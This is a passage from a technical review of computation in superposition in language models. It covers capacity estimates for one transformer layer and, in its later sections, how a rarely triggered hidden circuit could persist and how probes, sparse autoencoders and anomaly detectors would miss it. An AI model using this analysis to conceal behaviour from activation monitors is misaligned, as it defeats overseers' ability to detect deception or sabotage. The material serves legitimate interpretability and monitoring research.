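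In the learned code, each feature has strong positive weights, around 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and weights of about −0.02 to the rest. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. When a feature is on and positive, its strongly weighted neurons fire, and the small negative weights help keep the others silent. The output weights are nearly the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard matrix for undoing a linear map as well as possible. Because the sets of neurons overlap little, this is nearly the same as reading each feature from the neurons it activates.

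Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the code by recording the values that one feature produced on its neurons and placing them on the neurons of another feature with the same number of neurons. In every pair, the second feature then had the largest output. So the set of active neurons identifies the feature, and their exact values matter little.

A network rebuilt from only the list of which neurons serve which feature and three numbers (the strong weight, the weak weight and the scale of the output) came within 13% of the trained network's loss. A designed list did about as well, at 12%, if every feature had five neurons, every neuron served equally many features and the sets of neurons overlapped as little as possible. Random lists with no attempt to reduce overlap nearly doubled the loss. The trained network's small remaining advantage comes from differences between individual weights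 that nobody has fully explained.

This is probably the best evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. The code resembles the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues used to compute ANDs, and its five to seven neurons per feature are close to the √(d/k) = √(50/2) = 5 in their correction layer, though a match at one width could be a coincidence. But the outcome depends on the loss, and language models train on neither loss. They convert their outputs into probabilities with a nonlinear function, the softmax, and small errors on unlikely tokens usually change these probabilities only slightly. That suggests language models are closer to the case where sharing helps, but the toy experiments don't test this.

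### Learned circuits for ANDs

Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, and they learned a dense solution. In the standard setting, the networks had 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Exactly three inputs were on at a time, and a trained linear readout produced the ANDs. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no discernible pattern in which inputs got which value.

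Squared error did not prevent sharing here, and the weighting of the errors is a likely reason. With three of 100 inputs on, three pairs have both members on, 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither. Newgas weighted the errors so that the three groups count equally, which makes an error on a true AND count about 1,550 times as much as an error on a pair with both members off. Like raising errors to the fourth power, this puts little penalty on widespread small errors. Newgas justifies the weighting by arguing that later layers would need the true results.

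The dense solution appeared at nearly every width. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, the network spread every AND over all of them. Newgas suggests that weight decay favours this, because many small weights have a lower sum of squares than a few large ones. But the circuit needs sparse inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, narrow networks tended to learn the linear approximation 0.4(x + y) instead of an AND.

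A layer that makes the ANDs of features readable also makes their XORs readable. If y is always off in the training examples, x and x XOR y have the same value, so a probe could learn either, but the two give opposite answers when y is on. In Newgas's simplified example, the squared readout weights sum to about 46 for a single feature and 267 for the XOR, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights should usually learn x.

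Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for learned circuits by examining only the signs of the weights. Shi and colleagues report that, in small networks trained on formulas made of pairwise ANDs, this method revealed inputs routed to sets of neurons that belong to particular outputs. This routing resembles the part of Adler and Shavit's construction that handles inputs used in few ANDs. In a typical pattern, a neuron has positive weights from all the inputs of one AND and a negative offset, as in ReLU(x + y − 1). Such patterns appeared during training at nearly the same time as accuracy improved.

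### Splitting neurons to reduce interference

If sharing neurons causes errors, spreading the same number of weights over more neurons should reduce those errors. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this with 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four. The correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs in any group are on. They trained a network with eight neurons, then split each neuron into two, each with half of the original's inputs. They removed the smallest weights so that the total number of weights did not grow, and continued training.

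| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 neurons, not split | 78.7% |
| 16 neurons, inputs divided at random | 88.7% |
| 16 neurons, each group of inputs kept together | 99.4% |

Random splitting works because two groups interfere in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their inputs. When each neuron keeps a random half of its inputs, the chance of this falls to (1/2)⁸. There are also twice as many neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of about 128. But computing the AND of a group requires a neuron that receives all four of the group's inputs. If the halves are exactly equal, splitting a neuron keeps a particular group together only about one time in ten. With eight original neurons, roughly two groups in five then have no such neuron, which probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows.

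Splitting by group also gives the network information it would otherwise have to learn, because the pattern of missing connections shows which inputs belong together, so the random split is the fairer test. The random split gained ten percentage points without adding weights, so a network's performance can depend on how many neurons its weights are spread over, not only on how many weights it has.

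The original network had eight neurons for eight groups, so it didn't need to share neurons, but training produced a clear pattern of weights for only four of the groups. Some of the interference in trained networks may therefore come from imperfect training rather than a shortage of neurons. When Kong and colleagues added more groups to the eight-neuron network, the benefit of splitting grew up to about 16 groups and then levelled off. They also found gains from splitting in image classifiers.

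### Several inputs in one pass

Engineers have also designed networks to process several inputs at once. *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) does this with the binding operation of vector symbolic architectures. The method binds each input to its own random key, adds the results, runs the network once on the sum and then unbinds the answer for each input. The network's nonlinear steps would normally scramble the sum, so it has to learn transformations that keep the inputs apart.

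The image-recognition version ran about two to four times as fast as comparable ordinary networks, and its accuracy ranged from 0.7 percentage points higher to 3.2 points lower. A transformer version handled two to four inputs at once, and its average accuracy on a set of long-input tasks fell by 1.1 to 3.4 points. Both versions superpose whole inputs to the same function, so these losses measure interference between parallel runs of one computation and give little indication of how many different functions a layer can compute.

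### Loss and width in language models

If a language model of width d represents features in superposition, with roughly random directions, their mean squared overlap is 1/d, and the error from interference should also be proportional to 1/d. Liu, Liu and Gore found this overlap in the output layers of open models and also compared the models' losses. Shi and colleagues report that, in this comparison, the part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then reduce that part to 53% of its previous value, compared with the predicted 50%.

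The agreement is good, but it does not show that greater width lowers the loss, because wider models usually also have more layers and more parameters, and either could lower it. The prediction also depends on how often features occur. In the toy model behind it, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls steeply enough, as 1/i to some power α, the loss is instead inversely proportional to the width to the power 2(α − 1). With α = 2, doubling the width would cut the loss to a quarter. Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features, and token frequencies have an α near 1, where the simple prediction should hold, but the frequencies of the features inside the network are unknown.

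A better test would be whether measured interference predicts loss at a fixed width. Even a positive result would concern the features a model stores, not the functions it computes. Borobia and colleagues cite some more direct evidence about computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. Networks that pass superposed results through many layers would need this ability.

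### Evidence that neurons are clean

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had overestimated how mixed neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reexamined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are easy to interpret when the network is given later improvements in architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata concludes that the confusing neurons came from faults in the architecture, and that weak tools for studying them made the problem worse. Neurons in current language models can output both positive and negative values, and these two signs, called "neuron poles", may have different functions. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in language models have one main function.

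The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons matter on a single token. According to the summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the test used a model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons. Keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected groups and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

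That result came from a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has far more neurons. Whether neuron use becomes sparser with scale therefore depends on whether it is measured by share or by number, and the effort of explaining a single prediction depends on the number.

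In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing what a model computes as the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover unrelated topics, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented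 concepts related to the fact.

### Clean neurons and superposed features

These findings are compatible with superposition in the residual stream and even make it hard to avoid. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes superposition in the stream, which concerns storage, from superposition in the neurons, which concerns computation. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred neurons per dimension have written to the stream. Even if each neuron writes only one clear concept, the concepts' directions must overlap unless, on average, about a hundred or more neurons write each concept.

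Computation in superposition is harder to reconcile with the new evidence. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, every neuron writes to the outputs of about eleven unrelated features each time it fires. Shone and Dunlap's test should detect neurons of this kind, at least for concepts that can be put into words, and it found very few. If most neurons have a single function and each new feature depends on one neuron, a layer computes no more features than it has neurons.

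The "John" neuron serves two facts without interference because both have the same answer. A feature also need not depend on one neuron. By combining neurons with broader meanings, a model can distinguish many more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individually chosen neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a good part of the relevant information seems to lie in combinations of neurons.

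A neuron with one main function could also make small contributions to many other computations. Newgas's dense circuit spreads each AND over 1,000 neurons, each of which supplies only a tiny part of it. A description based on a neuron's strongest effects would omit such contributions. The tests that set weak neurons to zero limit the combined effect of these contributions, but only on average. If a circuit is needed on one token in 100,000, losing it could raise the loss on that token by 10 but the average loss by only 0.0001, well below the rise of 0.06 that the tests allow on an average loss of 2.

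## Estimates for one transformer layer, and the cost of a rarely active circuit

A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions is wide enough to read a million possible features when about 50 are active, but too narrow to compute the AND of every pair reliably. The weights of one MLP layer set a separate ceiling of roughly 11 million arbitrary ANDs. Only some of the inputs to these estimates are measurements:

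| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Width d | 4,096 | the actual width of several open models |
| Dictionary size m | 1,000,000 | assumption |
| Activity k | 20 to 100 | common settings of sparse autoencoders |
| Feature directions | random, length 1 | assumption |
| Feature values | 0 or 1, independent | assumption |
| Weights in the MLP layer | 134 million | calculation for 16,384 neurons |
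| Usable bits per weight | 2 | measurements on whole models |

### The size of the dictionary and the number of active features

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for open language models, includes a dictionary of about 64,000 directions for each of two models with a width of 4,096. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists other open dictionaries with 16,000 to 256,000 directions. However, Adler and Shavit cite researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought even that list was probably orders of magnitude too short.

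The choice of m matters little. With 50 active features, the width needed to read them all rises only from about 1,900 to 2,700 as the dictionary grows from 64,000 features to twelve million. One million is a convenient dictionary size between these two.

The activity k matters much more, and nobody can count a language model's active features directly. The usual substitute is an autoencoder's L0, the average number of directions it uses for each token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives target L0 ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 for Gemma Scope 2, the autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. The standard versions of the earlier Gemma Scope average close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders keep exactly the 50 or 100 largest values.

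These numbers are design choices, so they show how many directions give a tolerable reconstruction, which may differ from the number of features the model uses. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained an autoencoder that could use only five at a time (k = 5). It learned directions that mixed correlated features. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Training therefore favors the wrong dictionary when k is too low, and a good reconstruction is not evidence that k is right.

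Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the learned directions overlap least. This method gave the true L0 in the synthetic data, and in Gemma 2 2B it agreed with the L0 at which single directions best detected labelled properties. By this test, the L0 of most commonly used autoencoders is too low. The estimates below use k = 20, 50 and 100, and the higher values are probably more realistic.

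### Reading features and computing every AND

The formulas come from Li and colleagues. With the best threshold, reading every feature correctly requires a width of about k(λ₁ + λ₀)², and computing every pairwise AND requires about k(3λ₁ + λ₀)². As in their simulations, a standard normal variable exceeds λ₁ with probability 1/k and λ₀ with probability 1/(m − k).

For k = 50 and m = one million, λ₁ is 2.05 and λ₀ is 4.75. Their sum is 6.81, and 50 × 6.81² is about 2,300. For the ANDs, 3λ₁ + λ₀ is 10.91, and 50 × 10.91² is about 6,000.

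These widths are the middle of a gradual transition. At the width for reading, the highest absent feature stays below its level with a probability of about 37%, and so does the lowest present feature above its own, so both conditions hold on only about one input in seven. The success rate for ANDs at their transition is similar. A more useful table also gives approximate widths at which everything is right on 99% of inputs, found by adding up the tail probabilities of the readings:

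| Active features k | Reading all, transition | Reading all, 99% | Every AND, transition | Every AND, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 820 | 1,750 | 1,900 | 4,200 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 4,500 | 6,000 | 11,500 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 9,300 | 13,800 | 25,000 |

Li and colleagues also give a formula for the width needed to reach a chosen success rate. For ANDs with k = 50 and a 99% success rate, it gives about 14,000 dimensions, but it tended to overestimate the required width in their simulations.

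With 4,096 dimensions and 50 active features, the layer reads all million features correctly on about 97% of inputs. It computes all 500 billion ANDs correctly on far fewer than 1%. An average input produces about 1,000 false ANDs and misses about 16 of the 1,225 true ones. Nearly all the outputs are correct, but a later layer that relied on all of them would receive almost as many false positives as true positives.

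Computing ANDs takes more width than reading features because extreme readings of present features enter three times instead of once. At the transition, 4,096 dimensions are enough to read about 83 active features, but to compute every AND for about 37.

Shrinking the dictionary could also make the ANDs reliable, but with 50 active features, the transition for ANDs reaches 4,096 dimensions only when m falls from a million to about 570. Thresholding every feature before combining them would avoid the problem, but it would require one unit for each of the million features.

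Real features make the estimates less favourable in two ways. The number of active features varies from token to token, so a layer that works at an average of 50 may still fail on tokens with 90. Features also vary in strength. A feature that the model writes at half the strength of the others is subject to the same interference, so reading it as reliably takes about four times the width.

### Content outside the dictionary

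The stream also carries content that the dictionary omits. If this content has energy s and no preferred direction, the leading factor k in the width formulas becomes k + s.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) provide a way to estimate s. They trained autoencoders with 64 active directions on the middle layers of ten language models. In these layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, because early layers write a few extremely large values into the stream. This direction makes reconstructions look much better than they are. For Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the ten models, they left 12% to 33% of this remaining variance unexplained.

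If the dictionary leaves a third of the remaining variance unexplained, the unread content has about half as much energy as the features the dictionary covers, so s is about k/2. For k = 50, the transition for reading then rises from 2,300 to 3,500 dimensions, and the transition for ANDs rises from 6,000 to 8,900. The number of active features that 4,096 dimensions allow falls from 83 to 58 for reading and from 37 to 27 for ANDs. With 12% unexplained, the limit for reading is 74 active features.

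These reductions may be too large, since part of the unexplained variance could come from the autoencoder's poor estimates of the values of features already in the dictionary. The dictionaries are also uncertain. When Delisle and Tan repeated the training from different starting points, only 44% to 68% of the directions had a close match in another run.

The energy formula is suitable only for content that spreads over many directions, so it does not apply to the dominant direction. In GPT-2 this direction carries 97% of the variance, and counting it as unread content with no preferred direction would make s more than 30 times k. But the direction hardly changes, so a readout can exclude it by giving up one dimension out of thousands.

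### How many ANDs the weights can specify

The two weight matrices of an MLP layer with 16,384 neurons contain 134 million weights. At two usable bits each, they hold 268 million bits. Computing q ANDs in an arbitrary order takes about q log₂ q bits, which limits q to roughly 11 million, or about 700 per neuron.

A network that must be able to compute the ANDs of any ordered list of pairs needs more bits, because the bits must specify the pairs as well as their order. Each AND then takes about log₂(m²/2) bits, or 39 bits for a million features, which lowers the ceiling to about 7 million ANDs. Both ceilings assume that no bits are wasted, and it is unknown how close a trained layer can come to them. Adler and Shavit's explicit network needs on the order of q log² q weights to compute q ANDs. If the constant were one, 134 million weights would be enough for only about 400,000 ANDs.

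A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" resembles one of these gates because it connects a subject and a relation to an answer, so measurements of factual memory are relevant here. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer's MLP layer can store F facts with on the order of F log F parameters, provided that the attention layer adds little enough noise. This parameter count has the same form as the bound for ANDs.

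### The figure of two bits per parameter

The figure comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained language models on synthetic facts of known information content and found a limit of about two bits per parameter, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits. By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits. The models reached this limit after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but stored only one bit per parameter after 100.

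Later measurements fall between two and four bits per parameter, the range given in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) trained all the weights of a small model on random sequences and reached 3.95 bits, with the estimate still rising slowly. They also trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Adapters on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of equal size on the attention layers.

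The latest of these measurements initially seems to contradict the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, up to about 50,000 facts. The largest set contained about 700,000 bits, and the attention and MLP layers had 4,617 parameters, which gives about 150 bits for each of these parameters.

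This is because every entity had its own learned vector, and the table of these vectors made up 99% of the parameters in the largest model. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, with signs of levelling off.

The two-bit figure has therefore held up well for whole models trained on facts, but it doesn't show how the bits divide between a model's parts, so an MLP layer may hold more or less than two bits per weight. At four bits per weight, the first ceiling above would be about 22 million ANDs instead of 11 million.

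Such a list also causes much less interference than the full set of pairs. If a list contains 11 million random pairs from a million features, each feature has about 23 partners. With 50 features active, only about 1,150 listed ANDs have exactly one active input, compared with 50 million in the full set. If each listed AND has its own threshold unit, as in Li and colleagues' model, with a threshold of 1.66 and 4,096 dimensions, all the listed ANDs are right on about 98% of inputs. So although the stream is too narrow for every AND, it may be wide enough for as many as the weights can specify. An actual MLP layer would have to share its 16,384 neurons among the listed ANDs, which adds interference that this calculation omits.

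### The cost of a circuit that is usually off

Suppose a model contains a circuit that produces some unusual behaviour and is activated only by a rare combination of features. The circuit consists of 10,000 ANDs, each creating a new feature. At 39 bits per AND and two bits per weight, it takes up about 195,000 weights, or 0.15% of one MLP layer.

While the circuit is off, its features add nothing to the activation vector. They only slightly enlarge the pool of inactive features that interference could make look active. With 50 active features, enlarging this pool from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000 raises the width needed for reading by about 1.4 dimensions, whereas one more active feature would raise it by about 52. A layer could therefore contain many rarely used circuits without noticeably disturbing its ordinary work. Their number would depend more on the available weights than on the width of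 the stream.

When the circuit is active, its features add as much interference as any others. If 20 of them are active together with 50 ordinary features, the typical interference rises from 0.11 to 0.13, and the transition width for reading rises from 2,300 to 3,400. The other computations in this layer can mostly tolerate these increases.

The circuit must also be strong enough to affect the output despite the interference. Suppose a later layer reads one feature that the circuit writes, with at most one false detection per million tokens and at least 99% of real cases detected. The detection threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations of the interference above zero and 2.33 below the signal, so the signal must be about 7.1 standard deviations, or 0.78 when an ordinary feature has strength 1. Allowing one false detection per thousand tokens reduces this to 0.60.

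A circuit can write more weakly than this, staying below the interference in every individual reading, and still affect the output if a later computation combines the readings in the right way. For example, it could write 25 features at a strength of 0.16 each, and a reader that adds them up would get the same signal-to-noise ratio. It could also write at 100 tokens with a strength of about 0.08 each, if the interference is independent across tokens and an attention layer averages the results.

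### Circuits that leak

The calculation for an inactive circuit assumes that its outputs are zero, but its units still receive interference from the active features. If each of its 10,000 units passed on the noise in one reading, each would add an energy of k/d, or 0.012. Together they would add 122, more than the 50 active features do, and raise the width needed for reading from 2,300 to about 8,000. An inactive circuit adds little to the required width only if thresholds keep its units off, as in the corrected design for packing many small networks into a large one.

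How high the threshold must be depends on how common the AND's inputs are. If both are rare and absent, a threshold of 3/2 is almost ten standard deviations above the average sum, so the unit practically never fires by mistake. But a circuit might combine a rare trigger with something common, such as "this text is code". While the common feature is present, the unit fires wrongly on about 7 in 10,000 tokens, so a hundred such units would produce an average of one false output every 15 tokens or so. Raising the threshold to 1.66 cuts each unit's rate of false firing to about 1 in 80,000, but the unit then misses a few more real cases.

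Sharing neurons causes another kind of leak. If an ordinary feature activates a neuron that the rare circuit also uses, the neuron writes to the rare circuit's output directions. Later neurons have to cancel this output or be insensitive to it. Giving the circuit its own neurons avoids the leak, but neurons are scarcer than weights, since 100 neurons are 0.6% of the layer's neurons and 195,000 weights are only 0.15% of its weights.

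### Pressure to reuse the weights

While a rarely active circuit is off, training on other examples may change the weights it depends on. Weight decay also shrinks every weight a little at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates shrinks by half in about 23,000 steps. The circuit therefore lasts only if it reduces the loss often enough to offset both effects.

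Measurements of memory give some idea of how often a model must see a pattern to learn it. Models reached two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and a pattern that occurs once in ten billion tokens appears 1,000 times in ten trillion tokens of training text. But the models in those experiments saw all the facts equally often and didn't have to learn much else. Basareh and colleagues tested facts with very unequal frequencies and found that the required width grew in much the same way. However, even their rarest fact appeared in every training step, for up to 40,000 steps, so the result doesn't show that a model retains what it rarely sees.

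When capacity is scarce, models may lose specific details first. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual examples until their capacity is full, then begin to learn general patterns and memorise less. A circuit that serves one rare case would probably be at a disadvantage.

How much a model stores also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of a training set and compared two ways of training the same adapter. With supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of those of eight-digit secrets. With a reinforcement learning method, which only rewards answers the model produces, it stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets. Reinforcement learning is thus unlikely to create a circuit for a specific response that the model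 never produces, though it could strengthen an existing circuit for an occasional response.

However, a rare behaviour may not need many weights of its own. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed less width to store facts with regular structure, such as symmetric relations, than to store random facts, at least after a thorough search for good training settings. Similarly, a model that already has circuits for planning and for predicting what people believe could use them for deception, adding only the conditions for when to deceive. One extra AND takes about 39 bits, or 20 weights, so this arrangement would need far fewer weights than a separate circuit of 10,000 ANDs, and it would be easier to learn in training. It would also keep most of the relevant weights in regular use, which protects them from decay.

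### Features that occur together

The low interference from an inactive circuit also depends on its directions being unrelated to those of the active features. Suppose the trigger's direction has an overlap of +0.03 with each of 20 features active in a certain kind of text. Each overlap is only about twice the 1/64 typical of random directions, but together they raise the trigger's reading by 0.6, more than five times the typical interference. A detector with a threshold of 1/2 would then usually fire throughout such text, even when the trigger is absent.

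Training will probably create such overlaps, because networks tend to give partly aligned directions to features that occur together. A model can compensate by raising the threshold or subtracting the readings of the related features, but it learns to do this only from examples that contain the related features without the trigger. If such examples are rare in training, the circuit may turn on when the trigger is absent. A trigger unrelated to its surroundings, such as an arbitrary string of characters, avoids this problem, so the cost of its circuit is closest to the low figure calculated for random directions.

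## What a monitor that reads activations can miss

A monitor that reads activations can catch a rarely used circuit only on the few inputs that turn it on, because the circuit leaves almost no trace in the activation vector while it is off. The monitor computes a score from the activations while the model runs and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Such monitors need little compute, since a linear readout of a d-dimensional vector takes only d multiplications, and they can use information that never reaches the model's text.

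### Probes, dictionaries and anomaly detectors

To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts with and without some property, record the activations, and fit one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum, or score, is high when the property is present. They then use harmless text to set a threshold, for example the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. Because results depend on this threshold, papers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

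A monitor can also use a sparse autoencoder's *latents*, the values the autoencoder assigns to its dictionary directions on each input. Someone reads the texts that activate each latent, picks the latents that seem to represent something worrying, and sets the monitor to alert when any of them is active.

An anomaly detector can in principle catch behaviour that nobody has thought of, because it needs no list of worrying properties. It fits a description of ordinary activations, commonly their mean and covariance, and scores a new vector by its distance from the mean, measured in each direction relative to the usual spread. Superposition makes a single unfamiliar feature hard for it to detect. If an activation has d = 4,096 dimensions and k = 50 active features of unit strength in random directions, its variance is about k/d in every direction. The squared distance then averages d, with a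 standard deviation of about √(2d), or 90. An unfamiliar feature of the same strength adds d/k, or 82, which is less than one standard deviation. A detector set to flag 0.1% of ordinary vectors catches this feature less than 2% of the time. In contrast, the feature shifts the reading of a probe along its own direction by nine standard deviations.

An additional familiar feature would also add 82, so ordinary variation in the number of active features makes the unfamiliar one even harder to detect. The detector does better if the unfamiliar feature lies along a direction that ordinary text leaves almost unused.

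Unfamiliar features are also common as a group. If a model has 100,000 features that are each on for one token in 100,000, an average of one is on per token. A detector sensitive enough to flag every rare feature would raise alerts constantly, nearly all of them about harmless subjects.

### Features that a linear probe cannot isolate

A fixed linear readout needs more width than a method that estimates all the features together, and the difference matters most on unusual combinations of features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects probes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated activations as sums of sparse features, with more features than dimensions, and trained a linear probe to tell whether the first feature's value exceeded 1/2. They then evaluated the probe on combinations of features that never occurred in the training data.

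Suppose the training inputs combine feature 1 with feature 2, or feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. Feature 3 is then evidence that feature 1 is absent. If the probe has too few dimensions to isolate feature 1, it can reduce its training error by lowering its reading of feature 1 when feature 3 is present. That reading is too low when features 1 and 3 occur together.

With up to 500 features, sparse optimisation with a learned dictionary was right on 92% of the new combinations, and the linear probe on 83%. With the true dictionary, sparse optimisation reached about 97%, even with 10,000 features. But the learned dictionaries became so poor at larger sizes that the linear probe did better. Nonlinear reading therefore helps only if you already have good estimates of the directions.

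The difference nearly disappears on real activations. In eight text-classification tasks with the Gemma 2 2B model, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on features from sparse optimisation, 95.6% on the raw activations and 94.6% on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. However, the training and test texts were of the same kind, so these tasks don't include the new combinations of concepts that caused problems in the synthetic data. According to Barin-Pacela and Joshi's team, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

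A linear probe might have difficulty detecting lying. Suppose one feature represents that the stated answer is "yes" and another that the true answer is "yes". The statement is false when exactly one of these features is on, and no weighted sum of the two can detect this. A linear probe for lying can work only if the model has computed the comparison or represents something that accompanies lying, such as an intention to deceive. Wide layers with shared neurons can make such comparisons linearly readable as a by-product.

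Some evidence from large models suggests that more flexible probes help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on the same data to detect sabotage by AI agents. On the open model Kimi K3, the linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89. Small neural networks that read the same layers and token position reached 0.94, and two designs that also combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all four kinds scored within 0.05 of one another. The gain from 0.89 to 0.94 comes from nonlinearity alone, but the experiment doesn't show that superposition is the reason.

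### What dictionaries leave out

Training an autoencoder minimises the average reconstruction error, which rare features hardly affect. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 that is on for one token in 100,000 adds 0.00001 to the average squared error. A latent that lowers the squared error by only 0.001 on 2% of tokens reduces the average by twice as much. With a limited number of latents, training will therefore tend to produce latents that slightly refine common features rather than latents that represent rare ones. Rare features also supply few training examples. In the 500 million tokens used to train a typical open autoencoder, this feature would appear 5,000 times, and a feature that is on for one token in ten million would appear only 50 times.

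Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test in which a few features were very frequent and most were rare. Autoencoders recovered the frequent features better. The true features of language models are unknown, so researchers instead measure how much of the activation a dictionary fails to explain.

For the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries with up to 33.5 million latents left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. For Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted this formula to dictionaries with n latents:

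unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317

This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The constant, 18.6%, would be a floor, but it is extrapolated and could reflect the method rather than the model.

These percentages don't show how many features are missing, because part of the error comes from wrong values for features the dictionary contains. A measurement of influence is more relevant to a monitor. In an 18-layer model, researchers traced how input tokens affected the output through a dictionary of ten million latents. Weighted by influence, 39% of the paths passed through at least one error term, which stands for whatever the dictionary left out.

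A dictionary's errors are also systematic. A linear regression on the activations of Gemma models predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared size of the error. Contexts that were hard for small dictionaries remained hard for large ones, so a larger dictionary may fail in much the same contexts.

A monitor can miss cases of a feature even when the dictionary has a latent for it. Suppose one feature is on in every case of deception, and a second is on only when the deception concerns money. An autoencoder could use one latent for each. It could also add the general direction to the output of the money latent and keep the general latent inactive whenever the money latent is active. The reconstruction is equally exact, and the penalty on active latents is lower because one latent is active in the money cases instead of two. A monitor that reads only the general latent would then miss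 every case about money. Researchers call this *absorption* and have observed it in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", which had its own latent. In wider tests with first letters, the average rate of absorption reached about 35% in some dictionaries.

For properties that someone can name in advance, ordinary probes usually do better than sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B to test whether probes on autoencoder latents would help a practitioner who already tries several methods on the raw activations and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The practitioner would pick the latents for 14 tasks, but average performance on new data would fall slightly. The latents also brought no average gain when there were very few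 training examples or when only 5% of the examples were positive. Shi and colleagues report a similar result on 500 named concepts.

A dictionary is attractive mainly because it might suggest properties nobody thought to label, and these comparisons don't test that. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found latents that seemed to stand for deception and power-seeking, and changing selected latents altered the model's output as expected. But they chose the examples by hand and did not measure how reliably the latents would detect either behaviour.

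The *Hyperdimensional Probe* of Bronzini and colleagues translates activations into a vector symbolic code. It avoids two practical problems of autoencoders, because its concepts already have names and it reads the whole residual stream, so nobody has to choose a layer. It was trained on 395,944 analogies and tested on sentences with a different structure. In question answering, it tracked which concepts were readable just before and just after the model wrote its answer. As a monitor, it could report only the concepts in its fixed vocabulary, so it would miss a rare feature that nobody has named. In its basic form, it also translates only from activations to code, so it can't test whether the model uses the concepts it reports.

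### Readable information that the model may not use

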